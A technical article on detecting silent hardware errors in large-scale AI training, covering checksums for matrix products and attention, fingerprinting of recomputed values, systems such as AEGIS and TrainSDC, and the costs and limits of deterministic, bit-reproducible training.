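The figures for real GPUs may be too high. ByteDance found many of those GPUs because a training job had crashed or its loss had spiked, so the sample overrepresents faults with visible effects. The lower figures for injected faults don't have this bias. They also agree with the rate in AEGIS, where 3 of 18 incidents (17 percent) led to a visible failure.

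The delays matter as well. After 127 steps, the program may already have saved a checkpoint with the wrong weights.

A monitor should be judged on its false alarms as well as its coverage, because one that raised an alarm at every step would find every fault. Altenbernd and colleagues argue that any bound on gradients is hard to justify, because gradients can reach extreme values in normal training. They also point out that He and colleagues' method repeats steps whenever a value exceeds its bound, whether or not the error was harmful.

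Altenbernd and colleagues found a clearer sign of faults in attention, which computes a score for each pair of tokens and then converts the scores into weights. In normal training, the largest score changes smoothly from step to step. When they flipped exponent bits in the kernel that apparently computes the scores, the largest score jumped to between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰. Even an unusually large weight update wouldn't have that effect. The test takes little extra compute, since attention programs usually compute the largest scores anyway, but it reveals faults in only one kernel.

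### A checksum for matrix products

There is an inexpensive way to check matrix multiplication, the bulk of the arithmetic in training. *TrainSDC* traces the idea to a 1984 paper by Huang and Abraham. Multiplying a matrix by a column of ones, written **1**, adds up each of its rows. In a product of several matrices, it makes no difference which multiplication comes first, so

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

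The left side adds up the rows of the finished product. The right side gives the same sums without using the product at all.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. For the right side, the program adds up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies A by these two numbers:

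1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If a faulty chip returns 54 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 97 instead of 93, so this row contains an error of 4. To find the column, the program does the same calculation with column sums. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these sums by B gives 62 and 72, the correct column sums of the product.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum | Expected |
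|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 54 | 97 | 93 |
| Column sum | 62 | 76 | | |
| Expected | 62 | 72 | | |

The sums of the second row and the second column are both 4 too high, so the wrong entry is where they meet. The program could correct it by subtracting 4.

This is close to Prime95's sum check, which also predicts a sum of the outputs from sums of the inputs. In both checks, errors can cancel. If one entry in a row is 4 too high and another is 4 too low, the row sum is still right, though both column sums are wrong. A product with the rows (20, 21) and (42, 51) would pass both the row and column tests with all four entries wrong, but random errors will rarely cancel in this way.

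Checking the row sums takes little arithmetic. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions, and the check adds about 67 million, or 0.05 percent as many. The overhead is larger in practice because the chip also has to move the data.

### Why rounding hides errors

The two sums agree exactly for whole numbers, but for floating-point numbers they differ slightly even on a healthy chip, because the two calculations round at different points. The program therefore needs a threshold and misses any error below it.

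The classical threshold comes from a theorem about the worst case, in which all the rounding errors add up. It depends on n × u, where n is the number of products in each sum and u is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format. For n = 4,096, Ma and colleagues put n × u at about 0.0005 in float32 and 32 in bfloat16. The theorem requires n × u to be at most 0.01, so it applies to float32 but not to bfloat16.

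Ma and colleagues tried this check on their defective machines while training a small model in float32. It reported almost no errors except on one machine. When they ran it in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

They suggest three reasons for the poor result. The errors may have been too small to exceed a worst-case threshold, the extra work may have changed the load on the machines and made errors rarer, or the faults may affect operations other than matrix multiplication. ByteDance's later data support the last explanation, since matrix multiplication was the first kernel to fail on only 4 of 23 defective GPUs. The number format may also have mattered, because accelerators often use different circuits for float32 and bfloat16. The one machine with frequent alarms in float32 had made very few errors in the earlier bfloat16 comparison.

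Rounding in bfloat16 can hide a fault. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart, so rounding can change a result by up to 1. In a row of 2,048 such results, the rounding errors typically add up to about 26, so the row sum won't reveal a fault that changes one entry by 4, as in the example above. In float32, numbers of this size are only 0.00003 apart.

Lei and colleagues avoid the problem by adding up the entries before the chip rounds them to bfloat16. The matrix units of modern accelerators multiply bfloat16 inputs but add the products in float32, in a store called an accumulator. The chip rounds each entry to bfloat16 only after adding all its products. AEGIS takes its row sums from the accumulator, so they avoid that last and largest rounding error.

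To measure the benefit, Lei and colleagues injected errors of different sizes into training. They expressed each size as a multiple of the typical difference between the two sums in float32 on healthy hardware.

| Size of injected error | Found with bfloat16 sums | Found with float32 sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
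| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Sums in bfloat16 detected errors about as well as float32 sums only when the errors were roughly 10,000 times larger. In production, every fault that Lei and colleagues located with checksums was found using float32 sums. The method can't detect an error that occurs while the chip rounds an entry or writes it to memory, because it adds up the entries before rounding.

### A checksum for attention

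Attention consists of several matrix products with a nonlinear step between them, so ordinary checksums would require a separate test for each product. Lei and colleagues found a single condition that covers a large part of the computation.

The matrix P has one row per token, holding the weights that set how much that token draws on the others. A function called softmax produces these weights and makes every row add up to 1. The output is O = PV, where V holds the information drawn from each token.

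In the backward pass, the program receives dO, the gradient for the output, and calculates dV, the gradient for V:

dV = Pᵀ dO

Here Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying from the left by a row of ones, **1**ᵀ, adds up the columns:

**1**ᵀ dV = **1**ᵀ Pᵀ dO = (P**1**)ᵀ dO = **1**ᵀ dO

The last step works because P**1** contains the row sums of P, which are all 1. The column sums of dV must therefore equal those of dO. Attention divides each token's gradient among the tokens it attended to, in shares that add up to 1, so the total stays the same.

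In a two-token example, the first token attends only to itself, while the second puts 25 percent of its attention on the first and 75 percent on itself. If dO is 4 for the first token and 8 for the second, then dV is 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 6 for the first and 0.75 × 8 = 6 for the second. dO and dV each sum to 12 over the two tokens. If a fault changes the 0.25 to 0.5, dV for the first token becomes 8 and the dV total becomes 14, and the mismatch with dO exposes the error.

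The condition covers more than this one multiplication because of how FlashAttention, a widely used program for attention, saves memory. After the forward pass, it keeps only one number per row of P, which it needs to make the row add up to 1, and it recomputes the rest in the backward pass. If either pass computes a score incorrectly, the saved number doesn't match the recomputed scores and the row no longer adds up to 1. One comparison of column sums can therefore reveal errors in the scores or the softmax of either pass, as well as in dV.

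The identity holds only if each row of P adds up to 1. Some models use dropout, which randomly sets attention weights to zero during training and breaks this condition. Rounding also makes the row sums slightly inexact, so this check needs a threshold too. AEGIS again takes the sums from float32 accumulators.

The check can't detect an error that leaves the row sums at 1. If the second token's weights in the example were 75 and 25 percent instead of 25 and 75, dV would be 10 and 2, which still adds up to 12. This can happen when the queries or keys, from which attention computes its scores, are wrong before attention starts. Both passes then use the same wrong numbers, so their results are consistent. Such errors did the most lasting damage in *TrainSDC*'s forward-pass experiments. The identity also doesn't involve the output O or the gradients for the queries and keys, so errors in those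 calculations need other checks.

### Comparing values that training computes twice

To save memory, training programs often discard activations and compute them again when the backward pass needs them, a technique known as activation recomputation. In deterministic training on a healthy chip, the second result matches the first in every bit, so comparing the two needs no threshold and can reveal even a single-bit error.

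Keeping the first result for the comparison would use the memory that the program is meant to save. AEGIS keeps only a fingerprint of the result, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) of all the numbers in it. Each bit of the fingerprint is 1 if the number of ones in that position is odd and 0 if it is even. For the three numbers 0101, 0011 and 1110, the fingerprint is 1000. If the recomputation turns 0011 into 0111, the fingerprint becomes 1100 and the program detects the difference.

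A single wrong number always changes the fingerprint, but two errors in the same bit position cancel, and swapping two numbers leaves the fingerprint unchanged. *TrainSDC* therefore uses a second fingerprint that mixes each number with its position in the list.

The comparison works for any deterministic operation, including nonlinear ones, such as normalization, that matrix checksums can't cover. AEGIS also applies it to the attention scores that FlashAttention computes in both the forward and backward passes.

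To save time, AEGIS fingerprints only the last result in a chain of recomputed operations. Lei and colleagues say that an error in an earlier operation inevitably carries through to that result, but a later operation can round a small difference away. The fingerprints would then match, and the wrong intermediate value could still enter the gradient calculation.

The method adds little computation because training does the second calculation anyway. *TrainSDC* makes an exception for queries and keys. It computes them a second time only for the check, because errors in them hardly show in later activations or in the loss. This recomputation and its other protections together slowed the training of two small models by 1.65 to 6.76 percent.

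Recomputation on the same chip misses a defect that gives the same wrong result both times, but the faults that AEGIS met were irregular.

Exact comparisons also find software bugs. At ByteDance, the fingerprints stopped matching after the training program read invalid data and wrote outside the memory reserved for it. Poolside, the company that trained the Laguna models, compared the weights of its data-parallel copies and found several operations that didn't always give the same result. It also found a checkpointing error that left one copy with two optimizer settings in 64-bit precision while the others had them in 32-bit. Such a bug might otherwise have made the copies drift apart slowly for weeks.

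### How AEGIS combines the checks

AEGIS separates detecting a possible error from confirming it. Detection has to happen immediately, because training soon overwrites the data, but confirmation can happen later.

Checksum tests need a threshold for the differences they measure. AEGIS estimates the normal size of these differences from recent ones instead of using the worst-case theorem. This works because rounding differences depend on the size of the activations, which changes slowly. If a difference exceeds the threshold, AEGIS sets the calculation aside for confirmation and raises the threshold, for example by doubling it. After a period without alarms, it lowers the threshold in stages. Prime95 can use a fixed limit of 0.4 because its correct results are always whole numbers, whatever the size of the prime.

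AEGIS confirms an error in a matrix product by repeating part of the multiplication. In the forward pass, it stores only the row of A with the largest difference and the matching row of the result, because B contains the model's weights, which stay in memory anyway. For weight gradients, both inputs are temporary, so AEGIS stores one row of A, one column of B and the corresponding entries of the result. The repetition has to match the original in every bit, which removes the uncertainty about rounding. AEGIS reports an error only if the bits differ.

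In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator regularly waits for activations or gradients from its neighbours, and AEGIS runs most of its repetitions during these waits. It reserves a short period at the end of each training step for the rest. After a confirmed error, it reports the GPU and the operation so that engineers can remove the GPU and restart from an earlier checkpoint.

The confirmation step can in principle dismiss a real error. A checksum can detect a fault that produces the same wrong result every time, because the two sums come from different calculations. But if the same fault affects the repeated calculation, its result matches the original, and AEGIS attributes the difference between the sums to rounding.

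Comparing data-parallel groups provides some protection against this. All groups use the same weights, so their checksum differences should be similar in size for the same operation. At the end of each step, AEGIS finds the 90th percentile of these differences, the level that only a tenth of the groups exceed. If one group's difference is far above that level, for example a million times higher, AEGIS issues a warning but doesn't count it as a confirmed error. This wide margin keeps false alarms rare but misses smaller errors.

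*TrainSDC* makes a similar comparison with a threshold that adapts to normal variation. Each layer of a language model adds its results to the numbers it received, and *TrainSDC* measures how much this changes their typical size. Suppose the size grows by about 10 percent in most groups but by 50 percent in one. The program takes the difference between that group's growth and the median of the others, then divides it by the usual spread in recent steps. If the result exceeds the threshold, the program repeats the step. This takes little extra computation because the model's normalization layers already calculate most of the values used in the comparison.

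*TrainSDC* multiplies the loss by a power of two to limit the damage from errors in the backward pass, rather than to detect them. This makes all the gradients larger, so flipping one of the important exponent bits is more likely to shrink a gradient than to enlarge it.

### What AEGIS found

Exact comparison of recomputed values found 12 of the 18 incidents. Checksums and the warnings based on them found the other six. Exact comparison covered more kinds of operations, and AEGIS applied the checksums to only a sample, so the difference doesn't mean that exact comparison is twice as effective.

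The sampling kept the overhead at 0.86 percent on training jobs with about 10,000 GPUs, equivalent to the work of 86 GPUs. Without sampling, in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, the average overhead was 1.61 percent with row sums alone and 2.35 percent with row and column sums. Checking every matrix product with both sums would therefore take the work of about 150 more GPUs in a cluster of 10,000. That seems reasonable for a long run, especially since sampling is most likely to miss errors that occur only once.

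Lei and colleagues also looked for errors that AEGIS had missed. They periodically repeated deterministic training tasks on the cluster and compared the losses, and they investigated unexplained crashes and NaNs. They found only the one GPU whose error had occurred outside the model's main layers. This search could easily have missed other faulty GPUs, because a GPU that produces an error once in several days will usually pass a short repeated task, and most errors cause neither a crash nor a NaN.

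In a separate test, AEGIS detected faults on all eight defective machines available, with ten training runs on each. AEGIS had first identified at least two of the eight in production, so the test provides little information about faults that it can't detect. Three of the machines each triggered only one of the four kinds of check, and no single kind detected all eight. Dropping any kind of check to save time could therefore leave some defective GPUs in service.

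### Two kinds of 50 percent

Of the 21 warnings that AEGIS could not confirm, 11 (52 percent) came from GPUs that later tests proved defective. This measures something different from GIMPS's similar figure of about 50 percent, which is the share of flagged runs that were wrong.

GIMPS counted wrong results, while ByteDance counted warnings that came from defective hardware and did not determine whether the finished model was any worse. The comparable GIMPS figure would be the share of flagged runs that came from faulty computers, which was probably above 50 percent because a faulty computer could still produce a correct residue after going back to a save file.

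ByteDance's percentage also depends heavily on how one counts. If the one suspicious GPU behind six of the other warnings was also defective, the share rises from 52 to 81 percent. Counting each GPU only once would give another figure. Because AEGIS warns only about extreme differences, a lower threshold would probably have produced more false alarms and a smaller percentage.

A warning from AEGIS is therefore a good reason to test a GPU, but it doesn't give the probability that a training run has gone wrong.

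### Why no check covers a whole training step

The Gerbicz check tests millions of squarings with a single comparison. Training has no similar check, mainly because a training step combines many different operations.

Checksums work for matrix products because these are linear, which means that the sum of the inputs determines the sum of the outputs. Nonlinear operations generally lack this property, so their outputs can't be checked this way. For example, many neural networks use a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns 3 and −1 into 3 and 0 but leaves 1 and 1 unchanged. Both pairs of inputs add up to 2, but their outputs add up to 3 and 2.

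A few nonlinear operations have useful conditions to check, although Altenbernd and colleagues consider suitable conditions for such operations difficult or impossible to define. The outputs of softmax add up to 1, and a common form of normalization gives its outputs a mean square of 1 before scaling them. Both conditions still hold if a fault swaps two outputs, so they are much weaker checks than a matrix checksum.

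Checking operations separately also misses errors that occur between the checked operations. If a nonlinear operation produces a wrong activation and the chip then multiplies it correctly, the matrix product's checksum still matches. Prime95's sum check has the same limitation when a number changes between squarings. The Gerbicz check can find such an error even a million squarings later, because it tests whether each stored value follows from the one before. In training, a program has to check the operation where the error occurs, because checks on later operations won't detect it.

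Training steps also can't be checked together, as the squarings in a GIMPS test can. Each training step uses new data, and no known rule combines a thousand steps into one that takes little compute to verify.

Each existing method therefore protects only part of training. Checksums cover matrix products, fingerprints cover whatever the program recomputes, and comparing copies of the model covers the weight updates after the all-reduce. AEGIS still leaves out calculations outside the main layers and some elementwise operations.

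A second calculation can check any operation, linear or not, but collecting fingerprints everywhere slows training greatly. When Zheng and colleagues hashed the output of every kernel, training took nearly eight times as long, and they put the coverage at only 73.8 percent. Hashing only the data that accelerators exchange added 4.3 percent to the running time but reduced the coverage to less than 6 percent. Detailed monitoring can also hide a fault. Zheng and colleagues found that errors on two defective GPUs became rarer when they monitored the calculation closely, probably because the extra work changed its timing.

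## Can a training run be repeated exactly?

Developers can repeat a training run bit for bit on healthy hardware if they have prepared for it and keep the chips, the software and the division of work the same. Several large developers now train this way. Without that preparation, two runs on healthy hardware soon differ, which makes a small hardware error hard to tell from the ordinary differences.

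These differences have separate causes, though people often attribute them all to randomness. The program makes some random choices on purpose. The chips may also add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Changing the software or the number or type of chips also slightly changes the calculation.

### Random choices

A training program starts from random weights, shuffles the data and, in some models, applies dropout. These random choices can be repeated exactly because the program computes its random numbers with a formula, which always gives the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. Zheng and colleagues' definition of deterministic training therefore allows random choices, as long as the program can reproduce them from the same checkpoint.

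An exact repeat must use the data in the same order. If several processes prepare batches at once, the batches may arrive in whatever order the processes finish. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), which trained small models on medical data, avoided this by loading the data with a single thread.

AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* treats fixed seeds and bit-identical results as separate goals. Fixing seeds adds little overhead, but it doesn't control rounding.

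### The order of additions

On paper, the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. In float32 it can:

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 0

Neighbouring float32 numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so −10⁸ + 1 rounds back to −10⁸. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) says that rounding differences this large hardly ever occur in training, but small ones occur all the time.

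A GPU divides a long sum among many processing units. In the backward pass of attention, for example, many units contribute to the same gradient. The usual fast method is atomic addition, in which each unit adds its share to a total in memory as soon as the share is ready. No share gets lost, but the order of addition depends on which units finish first. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the same backward pass ten times on a GPU. The largest deviation in the gradients averaged 0.00024 when every token could attend to every other, and 0.00049 when tokens could attend only to earlier ones.

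The order can also change if the program picks a different kernel. Some libraries time several kernels and keep the fastest, which may vary from run to run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another cause in mixture-of-experts models. When several accelerators send data to the same buffer, they compete for places in it, so the gradients can end up in a different order.

Communication between machines has the same effect. An all-reduce can pass partial sums around a ring or combine them in a tree, and NVIDIA's communication library chooses a method to suit the network. If a network card fails, the library may switch to another method during a run. Zheng and colleagues ran one training job on five network layouts and compared the losses over 100 steps. The layout alone changed the loss by up to about 0.01.

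### Making training deterministic

ByteDance fixes these causes during normal training as well as in replays, because a replay has to use the same kernels and the same order as the original run. According to Zheng and colleagues, its engineers

- reproduce the same random sequences from the checkpoint;
- switch on the deterministic options in PyTorch, the software framework, and in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network kernels, and switch off cuDNN's search for the fastest kernel;
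- turn off automatic tuning of matrix multiplication;
- put atomic additions into a fixed order, and rewrite kernels whose results would still depend on timing;
- fix the communication method and the number of parallel channels, whatever the state of the network;
- fix the order in which mixture-of-experts models send out tokens.

Turning on the standard settings for determinism may not make a run repeatable. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes a language model whose results were bit-identical at only 30 percent of positions when the same program ran it twice. PyTorch's deterministic mode didn't solve the problem, which came from cuDNN's attention kernel. With that kernel disabled, every position matched, even on different machines, and the model ran no slower. vLLM's guide to repeatable experiments, *Reproducibility*, likewise tells users to uninstall FlashAttention-3 first.

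The only reliable test is to train twice and compare the results. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning* did this with a checksum of all the weights.

### What determinism costs

Zheng and colleagues found that step time differed by less than 0.01 percent between deterministic and ordinary training. Other published overheads are much higher, but most of them are for a single kernel or a stricter requirement.

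Adding in a fixed order is slow when processing units have to wait their turn, as they do in FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode. Qiang and colleagues reduced the waiting by having each unit start on a different part of the gradient, so that fewer units need the same total at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4* instead gives each unit its own buffer and adds up the buffers in a fixed order at the end. This takes more memory but lets the units work without waiting.

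The Chinese company Meituan used a similar method for attention in its LongCat-Flash model. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) also gives an extreme example of a slow deterministic kernel. The deterministic version of scatter-add, which adds gradients to selected places in a table, ran on a single processing unit and was up to 50 times slower than the ordinary version. The developers made it as fast as the ordinary version by spreading the work over all units in a fixed pattern.

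Some of the highest overhead figures come from running finished models rather than training them. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change how a kernel splits its sums. Batch-invariant kernels produce the same bits for a request regardless of what else is in the batch. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) report the overhead of such kernels. Training doesn't usually need this property, because a repeated run uses the same batches.

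| Source | What it covers | Cost of determinism |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Whole training step | Under 0.01% more time |
| Qiang and colleagues | Backward pass of attention, standard kernel | Up to 37.9% less throughput |
| *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* | Backward pass of attention, improved kernel | 5% less throughput |
| *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* | Small models, PyTorch's general setting | 20–30% overhead |
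| *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* | Small models, one rewritten operation | About 1% overhead |
| *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* | Batch-invariant matrix multiplication | About 20% less throughput |
| *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* | Batch-invariant use of a finished model | 61.5%, later about 34% |

ByteDance's figure is still surprisingly low. A kernel with 37.9 percent less throughput takes 61 percent longer. If the backward pass of attention normally took a tenth of each step, the standard deterministic kernel would add about 6 percent to the step time. Qiang and colleagues made whole layers about 5 percent faster on average by improving only this kernel, which also suggests that the standard one causes a slowdown of several percent. So ByteDance must either have had much better kernels or already have used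 mostly deterministic kernels in its ordinary training, but Zheng and colleagues don't say which.

Researchers disagree even within the company. In *OpGuard*, a paper partly from ByteDance, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call determinism across the whole software stack "too costly, if not infeasible" in production. They had to support several training frameworks and code from outside the company, which may explain why they reached a different conclusion. The 0.01 percent figure is best read as one well-prepared system's result. A developer starting with standard kernels should expect to lose a few percent, or to spend engineers' time on better kernels.

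### Who trains this way

Meituan trained LongCat-Flash on tens of thousands of accelerators for about 30 days with deterministic computation and communication, so its engineers could repeat any training step and get exactly the same loss. The company also required determinism for a later model, and the *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) extends the requirement to the flow of data. The report also describes new features that leave the loss bit-for-bit identical, so engineers can switch a feature on or off and immediately see whether it has introduced a bug.

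DeepSeek built deterministic and batch-invariant kernels for all stages of training and use of *DeepSeek-V4*. It reports "minimal performance overhead" but gives no figure. Zheng and colleagues note that Google's Gemini reports also describe deterministic replay.

Zheng et al. and Qiang et al. both say that deterministic training is becoming standard in the industry. The public evidence covers only a handful of companies, but it shows that the method works at the largest scale.

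### Why GIMPS results match on different machines

GIMPS volunteers have never needed to use the same chip or even the same program. The programs also add floating-point numbers in many different orders, but rounding to whole numbers after each squaring removes the resulting differences.

If one program calculates 5283.02 and another 5282.97, both round to 5283 and continue. After 136 million squarings, a PC and a GPU that have made no errors still agree in every digit. According to GIMPS, the mathematician Peter Montgomery showed that the whole calculation could use integers instead. A program that did this would also end with the same residue.

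Training also rounds, for example when it converts float32 results to bfloat16, and this removes most of the small differences but can't remove them all. The next bfloat16 number after 1 is 1.0078125, and the halfway point between them is 1.00390625. A float32 result of 1.003906 therefore rounds down to 1, while 1.003907 rounds up to 1.0078125, which makes a difference of a millionth nearly 8,000 times larger.

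A tiny difference between two calculations rarely changes how any single number rounds, but in a large matrix it will usually change some entries. If the calculations differ by a millionth in every entry, and all the entries are a little above 1, about one entry in 8,000 will round differently. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is about 2,000 entries.

Rounding in a GIMPS test leaves a wide margin for error because the exact result is always a whole number, which is as far as possible from a halfway point. In training, the exact result can lie anywhere, including right next to a halfway point, where even a tiny error can change the rounded value.

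### When the setup changes

Deterministic settings reproduce a calculation only if the program divides the work the same way each time. If two GPUs share a sum of four numbers, the result is (a + b) + (c + d). On a single GPU it may be ((a + b) + c) + d, which can round differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses this by making all setups add in the same tree-shaped order.

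Changing the number of GPUs can affect the loss much more than changing the network layout. Zheng and colleagues ran a training job on 64 healthy GPUs, on 64 GPUs including a defective one, and on 128 healthy GPUs. Moving to 128 GPUs changed the loss more than the defective GPU did. At times the losses of the two healthy runs differed by about 1, roughly a hundred times the effect of the network layout. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Zheng and colleagues point out that the training framework divides the model and merges kernels differently at different scales, so the two runs probably differed in more than the number of GPUs.

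This complicates checking a 10,000-GPU run on a smaller cluster. The check is still possible if the smaller cluster divides the model the same way, keeps the same order of operations, and differs only in running fewer data-parallel groups.

Different chips cause further differences. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) notes that even on one GPU, the matrix units and the ordinary arithmetic circuits can round at different points of the same calculation. Software also affects the results. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* compares two implementations of the same matrix multiplications with a more precise result from an ordinary processor, measuring errors in units of the last place, the gap between neighbouring numbers in the format. In one multiplication, the largest error was about 82,000 units with one implementation and 9 with the other. The larger error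 probably comes from a result close to zero, where the gaps are tiny, but it shows how far two correct programs can disagree.

Different setups can produce exactly the same results with enough work. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* mentions RepDL, software that specifies the rounding and the order of additions so that different machines get the same bits. Zhou and colleagues found that runs often matched exactly across different versions of the training code, and sometimes across different frameworks. They first had to give both runs the same data, seeds and kernel choices.

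If a developer didn't record the seeds, the order of the data or the software versions, they usually can't repeat the run exactly. A new run can then show only whether the original was roughly right.

### Comparing runs that don't match exactly

One option is to accept any difference below a set tolerance, but the tolerance is hard to choose. Zhou and colleagues point out that a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a model's raw output scores, while the same difference in the loss may indicate a serious bug.

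In one example from ByteDance, a model had trained for more than 3,000 steps on about a thousand GPUs when an unusual gradient norm triggered an alarm. Engineers spent five days repeating the run with different settings and kernels but made no progress. The cause was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. It affected a few rows of one table on one GPU, and only with certain combinations of tokens.

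The losses were identical to those of a correct run up to step 3,080, then differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. In a deterministic run, that difference is clear evidence of an error. But a tolerance wide enough for the five network layouts would have to be about 0.01, a thousand times larger, so the engineers would have noticed nothing until the damage had grown.

A small difference in the loss doesn't guarantee an equally good model either. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, changing the implementation of an operation can move the loss by only 0.0001 to 0.001 but benchmark scores by more than 5 percentage points. Some of the change in scores may be chance, but a developer who looked only at the loss wouldn't know the scores had changed.

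The alternative is a statistical test, which does not require determinism. The developer trains several times with different seeds to see how much healthy runs vary, then checks whether the suspect runs fall outside that range. This takes a lot of compute and can detect only fairly large effects.

If the spread of about 0.006 between Altenbernd and colleagues' healthy runs is the standard deviation, the losses of one suspect run and one healthy run must differ by about 0.017 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. To detect a difference of 0.006 four times out of five, the developer would need 16 runs of each kind. Detecting a difference of 0.001 equally often would take about 570 of each.

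Real defects can easily have effects that small. At a moderate learning rate, the worst of the 12 defective machines described earlier raised the final loss by 0.17 percent. If the loss was about 3, the difference is 0.005, and detecting it would take more than 20 runs on each side. That is feasible with small models but not with a frontier model, which a developer trains once.

Statistical comparisons also can't identify the faulty chip or the step at which it failed. They are useful for deciding whether a type of error matters, but they are a poor substitute for exact repetition when checking a particular run.

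### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers use after the main training, is the hardest part to repeat exactly. The model writes answers to problems, software scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Usually one program, the sampler, runs the model to write the answers, and another, the trainer, computes the updates. Both calculate the probability of every token, and with the same weights they should get the same number.

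In practice the sampler and the trainer don't match, because the sampler produces one token at a time while the trainer processes whole texts, and each divides its sums to suit its work. Zhu and colleagues measured this mismatch in a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Even between two runs of the same program with the same settings, the difference was 95 to 97 percent as large as the one between the sampler and the trainer.

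To test how fast a tiny difference grows, they also took a version of the system that otherwise gave identical bits and changed one number in the input for one token by the smallest possible amount. The probabilities of the following tokens then differed by 69 to 91 percent of the usual mismatch. The error spreads through attention and can change which expert receives a token when the choice is close. A tolerance is therefore of little use, since an error in the last bit can soon produce differences much like those from a far larger error.

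These differences can make a model worse as it trains. When Zhu and colleagues trained the model for 300 steps with unmodified programs, its accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3 to 2.2 percent. The model kept improving when the probabilities in both programs were identical. The sampler more often picks tokens to which it assigns a slightly higher probability than the trainer does, so the differences tend to have the same sign and add up over a long answer.

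Making both programs add in one agreed order removes the mismatch, but Zhu and colleagues found that this can reduce training throughput by up to 91 percent. Their system, UniMatch, lets each program keep its own order. Where possible, it has each GPU calculate complete results, which leaves no partial sums to combine. Elsewhere it converts the partial results to integers before adding them. In integers, the earlier sum of 10⁸, −10⁸ and 1 is 1 whichever two numbers are added first. A training step with UniMatch took between 2 percent less and 4 percent more time than with the unmodified programs.

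This resembles the way GIMPS gets matching results, except that UniMatch must first round each term to an integer scale, while the numbers in a GIMPS test are already integers. UniMatch could also serve as a hardware check if the sampler and the trainer run on different chips, because every token is then calculated twice and the results should match in every bit. However, the guarantee covers only the forward pass. Attention gradients still depend on how the trainer divides long texts.

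Asynchronous training makes a run hard to repeat exactly, whatever method of addition it uses. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a setup in which the sampler writes answers for the next batch while the trainer works on the current one. After each update, the sampler pauses briefly, loads the new weights and continues, but it keeps the intermediate results that it calculated with the old weights for the text so far. An answer can therefore begin with one version of the model and end with another, and the point where the version changes depends on how fast the machines were running.

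To repeat such an answer exactly, a developer would have to record every random choice and the token at which each change of weights took effect. The developers of that setup already save part of what they would need, because they record which experts the sampler used and make the trainer use the same ones. Saving the finished answers and treating them as ordinary training data is much easier. A deterministic trainer can then repeat its updates from a checkpoint, as in the main training. But repeating the updates doesn't check the sampler. If a defective chip made the sampler produce a wrong token, the trainer would learn from it in both runs, and the results would match.

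## How are repeated runs used to find a faulty chip?

When training is deterministic, engineers who suspect a faulty chip can repeat a calculation on several machines and look for the machine whose result differs. The AI start-up Adept described an early case in 2023.

Elsen and colleagues first noticed a NaN in the loss of a large training run. When they restarted from the last good checkpoint on the same machines, another NaN appeared at a different step. This didn't prove a hardware fault, because the training wasn't yet deterministic. They made it deterministic and repeated the run several times. The losses matched exactly until the first NaN, which still came at a different step each time. In one run, the loss differed slightly from all the earlier runs without any NaN appearing. The ECC counters showed nothing unusual.

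Elsen and colleagues found the faulty machine by running the same deterministic job separately on each machine, using all of its accelerators. One machine produced a different result within 1,000 seconds. After they replaced it, the training run continued for weeks without a NaN.

One rule of thumb is that a faulty machine usually makes an error within 1,000 seconds, rarely takes up to 10,000 and almost never takes longer. Since 10,000 seconds is less than three hours, a developer could test a whole cluster this way now and then. But the rule is based on the faults that Adept found. A machine that made one error a day on average would make one within 10,000 seconds only about 11 percent of the time. Otherwise it would pass the test and go back into service. Some of ByteDance's defective GPUs took days to make their next error.

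Whether repeated runs reveal a fault also depends on the job. When Elsen and colleagues compared only the results of matrix multiplications, the test only sometimes confirmed the fault. A training job also uses other circuits and memories and moves data between the accelerators and their host computer.

ByteDance uses a much shorter version of Adept's test. If a NaN appears and the standard hardware tests find nothing, Wan and colleagues have each machine load fixed weights into a small reference model and run one training step on fixed data, then compare the outputs bit for bit. One step is enough to catch a fault that appears nearly every time, but it will usually miss a rarer one. Lei and colleagues add that such tests can't cover all the input values that might trigger a fault.

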